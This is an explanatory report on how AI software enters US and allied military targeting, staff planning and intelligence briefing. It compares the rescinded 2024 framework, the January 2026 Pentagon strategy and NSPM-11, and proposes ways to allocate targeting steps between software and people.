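# Redesigning roles, doctrine, training and oversight for AI in military and government decisions

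## How military and government decisions are made, and where AI enters them

Armed forces and governments now use artificial intelligence to find targets, draft plans, sort intelligence and brief leaders. Very little of this software fires weapons. It works within procedures that staffs settled long before such software existed, and an institution that adopts it has to reconsider who checks what, how long a proper check takes, what people need to practise and who answers for mistakes. Many of the answers end up in doctrine, the official written guidance on how a force plans and fights. Most of the public record comes from the United States, particularly the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War).

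### The targeting cycle

Targeting means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each one, which need not be a bomb. The public reference for the American version is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon approved a newer edition in April 2026 but, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, has not released it. In the 2018 text the cycle has six phases, which often overlap:

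1. The commander states the objectives, the priorities and the criteria for identifying a target, and delegates any powers of approval.
2. Analysts study how the enemy's systems work (a fuel network, say), find the parts that matter and nominate targets, which the staff ranks in a list.
3. Planners compare the available weapons and other means with each target.
4. The commander decides, and the staff assigns forces.
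5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the effects, and their findings feed the next round.

Many people contribute to a decision to strike. Intelligence staff set the priorities for collection, operations staff coordinate and execute, and a military lawyer advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the force's own orders about when it may shoot. Civil affairs staff advise on protecting civilians. British doctrine also gives a role to a policy adviser. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal on strategy, explains that the British lawyer advises on whether the force could lawfully strike and the policy adviser on whether it should; a lawful strike can still wreck a ceasefire negotiation, for example.

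Staff use deliberate targeting for targets they can schedule in advance, and dynamic targeting for those that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The difference is timing, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against the common assumption that deliberate means fixed targets and dynamic means mobile ones. Dynamic targeting follows a shorter sequence, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For example, a drone camera picks up a suspicious vehicle, other sensors confirm that it is a truck carrying a missile launcher and where it is, and someone keeps it in view. A targeting cell then chooses a weapon, checks the restrictions and obtains approval. An aircraft attacks, and analysts examine what is left.

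AI first entered the targeting cycle in phase 2 and in the find, fix and track steps, where computer-vision programs label vehicles and buildings in video. It has since reached phase 3. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Pentagon's main targeting software proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for a given strike. Israel's forces use AI-enabled databases to "bank" thousands of targets before a conflict and keep the entries current, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI. Commanders still make the decisions in phases 1 and 4. In *Targeting at Machine Speed*, Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, argues for keeping it that way, with AI where it adds most and people at the key decision points. It is hard to say which points are key, because the commander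 in phase 4 considers only the targets nominated in phase 2, and does not see evidence missed in phase 2 that one of them is really a civilian building, such as a bakery.

### How a staff makes a plan

The US Army calls its planning procedure the military decision-making process. A staff receives a mission from a higher headquarters and analyses the task, the ground, the enemy, the time available and the gaps in its information. It then develops several courses of action, which are alternative plans for accomplishing the task. Officers wargame each plan against the enemy's likely moves and record where it fails. They then compare the results against criteria the commander has approved. The commander picks a plan, often after changing it, and the staff turns it into orders for subordinate units.

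Those orders settle some decisions ahead of time. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) describes a decision point as a moment when the commander expects to have to make a key choice. The staff lists the options for each decision point in a table, with the conditions that would call for each option. For example, the commander might plan to commit the reserve if the enemy reaches the bridge before noon. During the battle, someone then has to judge whether the condition has been met, despite conflicting reports and an enemy who is trying to deceive them.

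Language models now speed up the middle of this procedure, when staff develop and compare courses of action. *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026) describes officers who query doctrine and logistics databases in ordinary language and get several courses of action within minutes, where a traditional exercise left time to explore only a few. It cites US Air Force exercises that cut the evaluation of options from hours to minutes, and a November 2025 wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which novice planners also applied doctrine more deeply. The account of the wargame comes from an article that urges the Army to make such wargames the default. These reports mostly measure how many options staff produce and how quickly, which doesn't show whether any of the options would work.

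### From raw intelligence to a leader's desk

The third process carries information upwards. A minister or commander says what they need to know. Agencies collect satellite pictures, intercepted calls, reports from human sources and newspapers. Specialists make this material readable by translating, decrypting and labelling it. Analysts judge what it means and how sure they are, supervisors review the draft, and a briefer takes a short version to the person who asked. Each stage is meant to filter the information, and discards most of what it receives.

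Processing had been the bottleneck for years. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock with nobody watching the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Maven programme, recalls analysts spending 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Software that labels the pictures helps a great deal, and the volumes have grown accordingly. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that defence officials put Maven's intake at about 6 million pages of text a day.

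The later stages have changed more recently. People familiar with the work told the BBC that analysts viewed satellite images and drone video in Maven, and that the data then went to language models, which helped to identify possible targets. The same technology helped to prepare one-page reports for superiors, according to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, which relayed the BBC's findings. A model may therefore now contribute to the processing, the analysis and the report that the leader reads. An error that began with a doubtful photograph can reach the leader in a clearly written report that gives no sign of the doubt.

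### Hand-written rules, learned models and agents

"AI" covers very different kinds of software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) want to drop the word from these debates as far as possible, because an objection to one kind of system often fails against another. Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, when it ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Such a program does only what those experts foresaw, and anyone with access can read the rule behind an answer. Machine-learning programs work from examples. A program trained on thousands of labelled photographs of tanks will label new ones, and its mistakes depend on what the training photographs left out, such as snow or a tractor under a tarpaulin.

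Large language models are machine-learning systems that learn from enormous quantities of text. They summarise, answer questions and draft reports, but sometimes produce fluent statements that are false. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a series of actions. It might search a database, calculate a route and fill in a request before a person looks at any of it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in the announcement reported by Bloomberg that the department was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders.

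Products often combine these kinds of software. MetaConstellation, from the American data company Palantir, includes vision models that track objects, language software that reads text feeds, alerts based on rules the user writes, and a text box for questions in plain English. An officer who gets a warning from such a product may not know whether a rule or a learned model produced it, although the two need different checks.

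### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system sorts information, nominates targets or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. Maven is one example, and another is Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people as suspected militants. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. An example is a munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects. Both kinds of system may use the same algorithm. A vision model can draw a box on an analyst's screen or steer a drone through its last kilometre, and the difference is whether anyone has to act on the output.

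Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the degree of human involvement this requires depends on context. The E-International Relations essay cites a congressional research report that calls this flexibility intentional. Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", which also has no single agreed definition.

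People usually describe the human part by its place in a loop:

- *In the loop*: a person must start each action. An officer looks at a vehicle that software has flagged and orders the strike, and without the order nothing happens.
- *On the loop*: a person monitors and can stop the system. A ship's air defences fire at incoming missiles automatically while an operator watches with a hand near the override.
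- *Out of the loop*: no person takes part once the system is running, as with the radar-seeking munition after launch.

The newest American doctrine describes current practice as having people in the loop and predicts a move towards systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that commanders insist on a line between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain".

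Keeping a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it seems because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Suppose the software labels a truck as a missile launcher, but the video also shows two children climbing down from the back. An analyst who has seen the software correctly label two hundred trucks may confirm this label without noticing the children.

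### The Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on it early but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. The project produced a software platform called the Maven Smart System. CSIS has pieced together the fullest public account of the platform, partly from unpublished Palantir documents.

The system takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence, documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians, and shows the user a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024 and from considerably more since. Vision models mark possible targets in live video with yellow boxes. The user selects a detection, compares nearby strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike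 and watches the result through the same feeds. Stanley says this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

Three tools built on language models run on top of the map. One answers questions about documents that the user uploads, another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information, and a third lets people build small functions without writing code. Until this year the models came from the AI company Anthropic, which then fell out with the Pentagon over limits on their use. An official told the BBC that the Pentagon has now stopped using Anthropic's products (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, names xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.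 He told an interviewer that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That may be true, but analysts who had learned where the old models tended to go wrong now have to learn where the new ones do.

Every American regional command was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. A deputy commander told Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, that NATO is spreading it through its own headquarters. Since October the whole US Marine Corps, including reserves, has been entitled to accounts. Nobody has published a current count of users. CSIS estimates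 roughly 80,000 by starting from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. By the Marines' own count, about 5,500 of them used the system in one month before an August training summit.

### Who decides when software prepares the decision

*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators this spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." By the definitions above, he may well be right. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where AI may be used in the steps leading up to them. A person can therefore remain fully responsible legally while software determines what they see and how long they have to judge it. Members of Congress have asked whether this contributed to the February strike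 on a school in Minab, Iran.

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The War on the Rocks essay divides the day by the number of targets to get about 86 seconds per decision, but nobody measured how long the reviews took. Several cells can work in parallel, and a target from the deliberate route may have had weeks of scrutiny before the war began. Sankar's figures are in some ways more informative. He says planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming eight-hour working days, that is a fall from about four hours of staff time per strike to about 14 seconds. Sankar is a contractor praising his product, and planning time isn't review time. Still, people spent some of those four hours looking at the target and asking each other about it, and a force that saves that time has to make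 room for those questions elsewhere in the process.

The information a decision-maker sees is harder to quantify. The E-International Relations essay argues that a decision is the output of a process, so changing an input changes the decision, regardless of who formally makes it. War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options reach the commander.

Human staffs also filter what commanders see, so AI should be compared with real staffs rather than ideal ones. Generals do not read the raw intercepts, and a tired major can leave out an option just as an algorithm can. But a commander can ask the major why, and an inquiry can do so afterwards. The American review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, for example, reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. A learned model may leave no reasoning that anyone can follow, and one flaw in it can recur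 at every headquarters that runs it.

CSIS is optimistic that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. Its best evidence is a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. This comparison shows a large saving in labour for the same output, but judging rigour requires knowing how many of the machine's mistakes those 20 people caught.

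## Choosing the rules that govern every use

Rules set well above the headquarters that uses a system determine whether anyone has to count those missed mistakes before the system goes into use. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. Large institutions can't negotiate the terms of every tool from scratch, so they write a framework that applies to all of their systems.

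Suppose a targeting cell wants software that estimates how many civilians are inside a building before a strike. The framework has to answer five questions about it:

1. Is this use forbidden, either outright or unless the cell meets certain conditions?
2. Who may accept the risk that an estimate is wrong?
3. What must the cell test before anyone relies on the software?
4. Who may grant an exception if the cell says it can't wait?
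5. What must the cell report, and to whom?

A flat ban is easy to enforce, but it also rules out a version of the tool that works better than a tired officer studying a photograph. A senior official who approves every use will notice when six cells have the same problem, but knows little about any one building and will soon have a backlog of requests. The local commander knows more, but is also planning the strike and so has a reason to be lenient. Exceptions need an expiry date, because a cell that has gone a year without testing will be reluctant to start. Someone also has to count the exceptions, or nobody will notice when they become routine.

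### Lists of principles

Most institutions began with a short list of principles. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. NATO's 2021 list has six: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias.

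Governments with very different laws can agree on such a list, which is an advantage in an alliance. But it leaves most of the five questions open. The civilian-counting tool should be reliable, but neither list gives a figure for judging whether a tool that misses one person in ten is reliable enough. Neither names an official who may accept the risk or grant an exception. NATO leaves that to its members.

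Britain has gone further with the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which turns five British principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, reliability) into instructions for the ministry's staff. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer accountable for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks alongside legal and safety ones. JSP 936 is therefore better than NATO's list at establishing who owns a risk and what a team must examine first. It relies more on conditions and existing law than on bans. Reports go up the ministry's hierarchy, and outsiders see little of them.

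The American record shows that principles can be followed unevenly when no firm instructions back them. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for putting its AI principles into practice, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes what a watchdog learned from officials on ten AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said that their project requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, which may be encouraging because it means that they had looked for them. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the tenets appear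 only in a memo, which lacks the standing of a department instruction.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office meant to help these projects had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that closer collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. Other institutions can easily check for the same trouble by asking who holds the oversight posts and when the council last met.

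### The 2024 framework

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and, under it, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The framework is still worth reading closely because it answered all five questions publicly and in detail.

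It forbade nine uses. Agencies could not, for example, infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. Some bans were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and with oversight from the trained people responsible for such estimates. Agencies also had to warn readers when an intelligence report was based solely on AI output.

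A second tier covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue with safeguards. These included labelling someone a suspected terrorist if the label could affect the person's safety or liberty, so an American counterpart of Lavender would probably have qualified. Target nomination in general fell only under a catch-all for AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision that creates significant risks. That wording is open to argument, because an officer who approves nearly everything the software nominates can still say that his own judgment was the principal basis for each strike. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon directive.

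An agency had to follow twelve practices before using a high-impact system. It had to document the system's purpose, expected benefit and possible failures, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It had to check that the data fitted the task, test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Operators needed training in the system's limits, and the agency needed a process to counter automation bias. The agency also had to keep monitoring the system after deployment. It could not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

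An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of the twelve practices, but not the nine bans, for up to a year and could renew the waiver. The officer first had to determine in writing that the practice would increase certain risks, seriously damage national security or obstruct critical operations. The officer could not delegate this power, and had to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments also had to publish a yearly count of waivers. Breaking Defense (2024) described the aim as regulating sensitive uses without slowing the race with China.

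The weak point was the Chief AI Officer's job description, which also required the officer to remove barriers to AI and advocate its benefits, inside the agency and to the public. Someone whose success depends on adoption will believe more readily than most people that a test is an unacceptable obstacle.

### The January 2026 strategy

By contrast, the strategy the Pentagon issued on 9 January under its new name, Department of War (2026), tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means roughly how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

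The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. One develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to executing the kill chain. Another offers leading commercial models to the department's three million personnel. The Pentagon's AI office must make the newest models available to users within 30 days of public release. A six-week test that began on the day of release would end 12 days after that deadline.

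A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where it wants blockers removed. The board can't waive the law of war or the tests that Congress has ordered, but much of the department's own AI guidance, including the six tenets, isn't based on statute. The strategy doesn't require the board to assess a waiver's risk in writing, give it an expiry date or publish how many it grants. For almost five months, the 2024 framework was also formally in force, and the two documents gave different people the power to waive a test.

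The reports the strategy requires are mostly about speed. The AI office must measure how quickly projects deploy and update systems, how much people use them, and how they affect the mission. The usage and mission figures will largely decide future funding. The office could define "mission impact" to include mistakes, but usage figures can't show them, because an analyst who confirms two hundred wrong labels has still used the system two hundred times.

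The strategy also redefines "responsible AI". It rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses, and it requires contract terms to match. It doesn't mention the 2020 principles, though it requires the AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the new approach.

### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25 on 5 June, extends a similar approach to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security system. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) sees in it a decisive shift from governance first to adoption first. The memorandum has four pillars:

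- *Adoption*: agencies find missions where AI helps, remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available without delay.
- *Adaptation*: agencies take commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where security or the mission rules those out.
- *Assurance*: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. No supplier may be able to disable a system, or materially change it without the government's approval.
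- *Accountability*: agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for meeting these obligations.

In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the pillars into contract requirements, so the pillars may affect suppliers before they affect most officers.

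Two of the memorandum's definitions matter a great deal for human oversight. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Engineers steer the civilian-counting tool when they retrain it to err towards higher numbers, and an officer controls it when she notices that it overlooks people under awnings and stops using it. A tool that does exactly what its engineers asked is steerable, but it is not controlled if nobody at the headquarters using it learns what happened after the strikes.

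Neither definition specifies how quickly anyone must act. Someone who monitors outcomes and corrects the system afterwards meets the definition of control, even if the first outcome was a strike on an occupied building. The 2020 principle of governability was stricter because it included the ability to avoid unintended consequences as well as detect them.

| | 2024 framework (rescinded) | January 2026 strategy | NSPM-11 |
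|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine, some of them conditional | None listed; rejects models with ideological tuning or supplier limits on lawful military use | Censorship, ideological bias, unlawful or unauthorised surveillance |
| Who may accept risk | Officials whom each agency names; senior leaders for significant risks | One accountable leader per pace-setting project | Not specified; commanders and agency heads remain accountable |
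| Tests before use | Realistic test; independent evaluation where practicable | None specified | Testing required; standard methods still to come |
| Exceptions | Chief AI Officer, for up to a year, renewable | Barrier Removal Board, for any non-statutory requirement | Agency heads, for up to a year, to keep a supplier otherwise due for termination |
| Reports | Yearly inventory; waivers within three days; public count of waivers | Monthly progress, mostly on speed and use | Supplier exceptions within 30 days; other reporting left to a later policy |

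The exceptions in NSPM-11 concern suppliers rather than safeguards. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head who wants to keep such a company needs a time-limited waiver and must report it to the White House. The memorandum sets up no procedure for waiving a safety test.

### What has appeared since June

NSPM-11 gave officials until 3 September to produce four documents: an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a plan for computing power. As of late October, web and press searches had found no announcement of the updated directive or the governance policy. Either may exist in draft or in restricted circulation.

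The governance policy matters most for the five questions because it is supposed to contain the new reporting requirements. It should also follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. According to the summary in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), those rules require risk management for high-impact uses and a Chief AI Officer in each agency. Much of the 2024 structure could therefore return in the new policy.

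A longer list was due on 3 October, including faster procurement procedures, a training curriculum, a joint strategy on AI risk and standard testing methods. Outsiders will struggle to check most of these. For instance, White House officials review the risk strategy and testing methods before publication, so the agencies could meet the deadline without any public record of it.

Adoption has been easier to see. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that in May, a month before the memorandum, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) cites reports that the National Security Agency planned to begin a reorganisation in October that would include a new AI centre. The CIA has opened an office for corporate partnerships, which has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell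 and SpaceX.

### The dispute over speed and safeguards

Supporters of the new rules argue that slow adoption is a security risk. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are fielding AI with little regard for human oversight. CIA Director John Ratcliffe says his agency can't wait for a risk-free approach because none exists.

This objection has some merit. The 2024 framework made agencies justify using AI but required no one to justify doing without it. If software would spot civilians whom a tired analyst misses, each month of paperwork leads to deaths that no inventory records. But the framework let a single official sign waivers for urgent cases. The yearly counts would have been a good place to look for evidence of whether those waivers came quickly enough. Neither the memorandum nor the fact sheet cites those counts or names a system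 that the rules delayed.

Careful testing also may not slow a force down overall. According to the GAO audit, the Pentagon created its responsible AI programme partly to speed adoption, reasoning that troops will take up systems they can trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as operationally effective AI. Nobody in this debate has published a measurement of how much time the safeguards added or saved.

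Supporters also say that accountability stays with the chain of command, and the text partly supports this. It keeps commanders and agency heads responsible "at every level of command", but only for the obligations in that pillar, which cover speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Commanders were already legally responsible for their strikes, and a commander can be accountable for a bad estimate even if they had no say in whether anyone tested the software. The 2024 framework addressed this by requiring agencies to identify who assesses a system's risks and to hold developers and users accountable as well as leaders.

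Critics such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, say that the administration has stripped out protections. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. The texts largely support the critics on the specific prohibitions. NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the conditions on casualty estimates, the warning on AI-only intelligence reports or the ban on inferring someone's religion from biometrics. Three of the nine bans mostly restated existing law that still applies, so losing them matters less than it may appear. One of these, for example, forbade agencies to suppress speech unlawfully.

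The critics are right about reporting too, at least for now. The inventory, the three-day notice and the public count of waivers all depended on guidance that the president has rescinded, and the policy that might replace them has not appeared. Agencies may still be following internal rules written under the old framework, since NSPM-11 requires them to update their policies only after the new guidance arrives. Congress could also put some of the bans into law through the 2027 defence bill. But the audit gives reason not to idealise the old framework. It found that the Pentagon's own council on responsible AI went months without meeting while the framework was formally in force.

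The Pentagon has set specific rules for programmers who use AI to write code. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, give it the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand, and record which models and versions they used. A person must approve any AI-written change to safety-critical functions. Neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 requires as much when a model produces a list of targets.

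## Deciding which steps a machine may take

A headquarters can write a comparable rule for its own target lists by deciding what software may do and what a person must do at each step of the decision. Engineers call this function allocation. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, place it in the design stage, when developers can still change what users can see and alter. By the time a unit receives a finished product, the developers have already settled much of the allocation, whether or not they meant to.

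The procedure runs as follows:

1. Split the decision into steps small enough that each has an output someone could check, such as "this is a fuel truck".
2. Judge each step by what an error would cost, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is, whether a person can check the answer, and whether conditions match those of the tests.
3. Set a level of automation for the step, from a person working unaided to software acting alone.
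4. Write down the conditions under which that level drops, and who has to notice them.
5. Name the person who answers for the step.

The named person needs the power to stop the step as well as the duty to answer for it. Boardman and McNeish, two British government scientists, use the term "nominal human control" for cases where an institution includes a person mainly to satisfy policy and gives them little real influence. That person takes the blame when something goes wrong, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who signs the estimate of civilian harm but can't see its inputs or delay the strike has only nominal control.

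Lowering the level during an operation also takes preparation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person can take over from a failing system only if they already understand the situation well enough. An analyst who has spent six hours looking at yellow boxes may not know what is happening on the road between them. The cell therefore has to keep someone following the raw video, or accept a pause while someone catches up.

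### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard tool for the third step. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a drone might search a road automatically while a pilot steers every attack by hand. A single label for the drone, such as "semi-autonomous", would not show which stages are automated.

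Their model builds on an older ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At level 10 it acts without regard to anyone. A person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. If a weapon's operator is busy on another call, a level 5 system waits for approval, but a level 6 system fires once the time for a veto runs out.

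The early stages also have levels of automation, although these are easier to overlook. Software that highlights vehicles in a video leaves the rest of the picture visible. A more highly automated system passes on only the clips that contain vehicles, so the analyst would miss a school bus stop that appears in one of the other clips.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a proposed level of automation first by its effects on people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of its errors. It is uncertain whether the model predicts the effects on people well. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to another researcher, agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial tasks to real working environments. The model is therefore a good way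 to write down an allocation, but a headquarters still has to test the allocation with a real crew.

### Why cheap prediction makes judgement more valuable

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a general reason for keeping people in some steps. They treat AI as a way of making prediction easier, where prediction means using the information you have to fill in what you don't. As prediction becomes easier, good data and judgement about which outcomes matter become more valuable, because prediction depends on both. Both are often lacking in war, because enemies hide and deceive, and commanders may disagree about their aims. Automation is therefore most promising where data are good and the aim is clear.

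Whether to strike a target depends on the benefit and harm at stake as well as on the predicted probability. Suppose software gives a 94 percent probability that a truck carries a missile launcher. Call the benefit of destroying a real launcher *B* and the harm of hitting a civilian truck *C*. On average, a strike does more good than harm only if the probability is above *C* / (*B* + *C*). At 94 percent, striking is the better choice if *C* is ten times *B*, which puts the threshold at 91 percent, but not if *C* is fifty times *B*, which raises it to 98 percent.

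The law of war requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. These duties don't reduce to a ratio like this. But any cut-off in the software implies one, so an engineer who picked 90 percent because it gave a manageable number of alerts has made part of the commander's judgement for him.

The 94 percent also depends on data. It is accurate only if about 94 in every 100 trucks with that score, in conditions like today's, carry launchers. An enemy who learns which features the software uses to identify launchers can build decoys or hide a launcher under a bread van's canopy.

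### A strike on a moving vehicle

Suppose a drone films a truck at dusk, heading towards a town. The truck may be carrying a launcher. One defensible allocation would be:

| Step | What the software does | When people do more | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks vehicles without hiding the rest of the picture | Fog, snow, a new sensor or an unfamiliar region | Intelligence watch officer |
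| Identification | Offers a label after an analyst has formed a view | Reports of decoys, a recent model update or unknown training data | Senior imagery analyst |
| No-strike check | Blocks the strike on a match, but can't clear it | An old list, or a vehicle that might be an ambulance or aid truck | Targeting officer |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Calculates the area at risk along the road ahead | Houses, traffic or people near that area | Officer trained in such estimates |
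| Weapon choice | Ranks weapons within limits that a person sets | No weapon stays within the limits | Strike planner |
| Approval | Assembles the evidence | Always a person; if time runs out, no strike | Commander |
| Assessment | Compares images from before and after | Any sign of civilian casualties | Analyst from outside the cell |

Machines can do most of the detection because a false alarm takes up only a few seconds of an analyst's time. Identification deserves far more human effort because every later step relies on it and a person can still check it against the video.

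The no-strike check compares the target with a list of places and objects that the force must not hit, such as hospitals. Software searches a list faster and more completely than a person. But "no match" means only that the truck isn't on the list, and few lists contain moving trucks. The software may therefore stop a strike by itself, since a strike stopped by mistake can usually go ahead later, but it may never clear one, since nobody can undo a wrong strike.

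The estimate of civilian harm goes out of date quickly. At 50 kilometres an hour, a targeted truck travels about 400 metres during a weapon's 30-second flight. An estimate for the empty road where the truck is now leaves out the people queuing for a bus where the weapon will land. The software can do this calculation well, but a person has to check for civilians at the point of impact.

Choosing a weapon depends mostly on range, fuel and time, which people can check. The danger is in how software ranks the options. If it ranks them by speed, it may put the largest bomb first because the nearest aircraft carries it. The planner should therefore set a limit on the blast before seeing the list.

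Assessment is rarely as urgent as the earlier steps, but an error there can do damage later. If analysts record a burnt-out bread van as a destroyed launcher, engineers may use the picture to train the next version of the system.

Forces have to decide beforehand which steps a machine may take. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, imagines a commander with ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's model. A partner's intelligence cell spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements, but the commander has never met anyone in it. The commander's lawyer gets thirty seconds. The commander improvises a checking procedure, and it happens to work.

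The article proposes that Australia publish a matrix of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI, with a procedure for each of the 45 combinations. It leaves the procedures for the armed forces to write. It also suggests flagging recommendations that come from a partner, from a recently updated model or from data of unknown origin. Lowering the level of automation for these recommendations as well, as in the table above, would be safer, because the flag would change the paperwork but wouldn't stop the strike.

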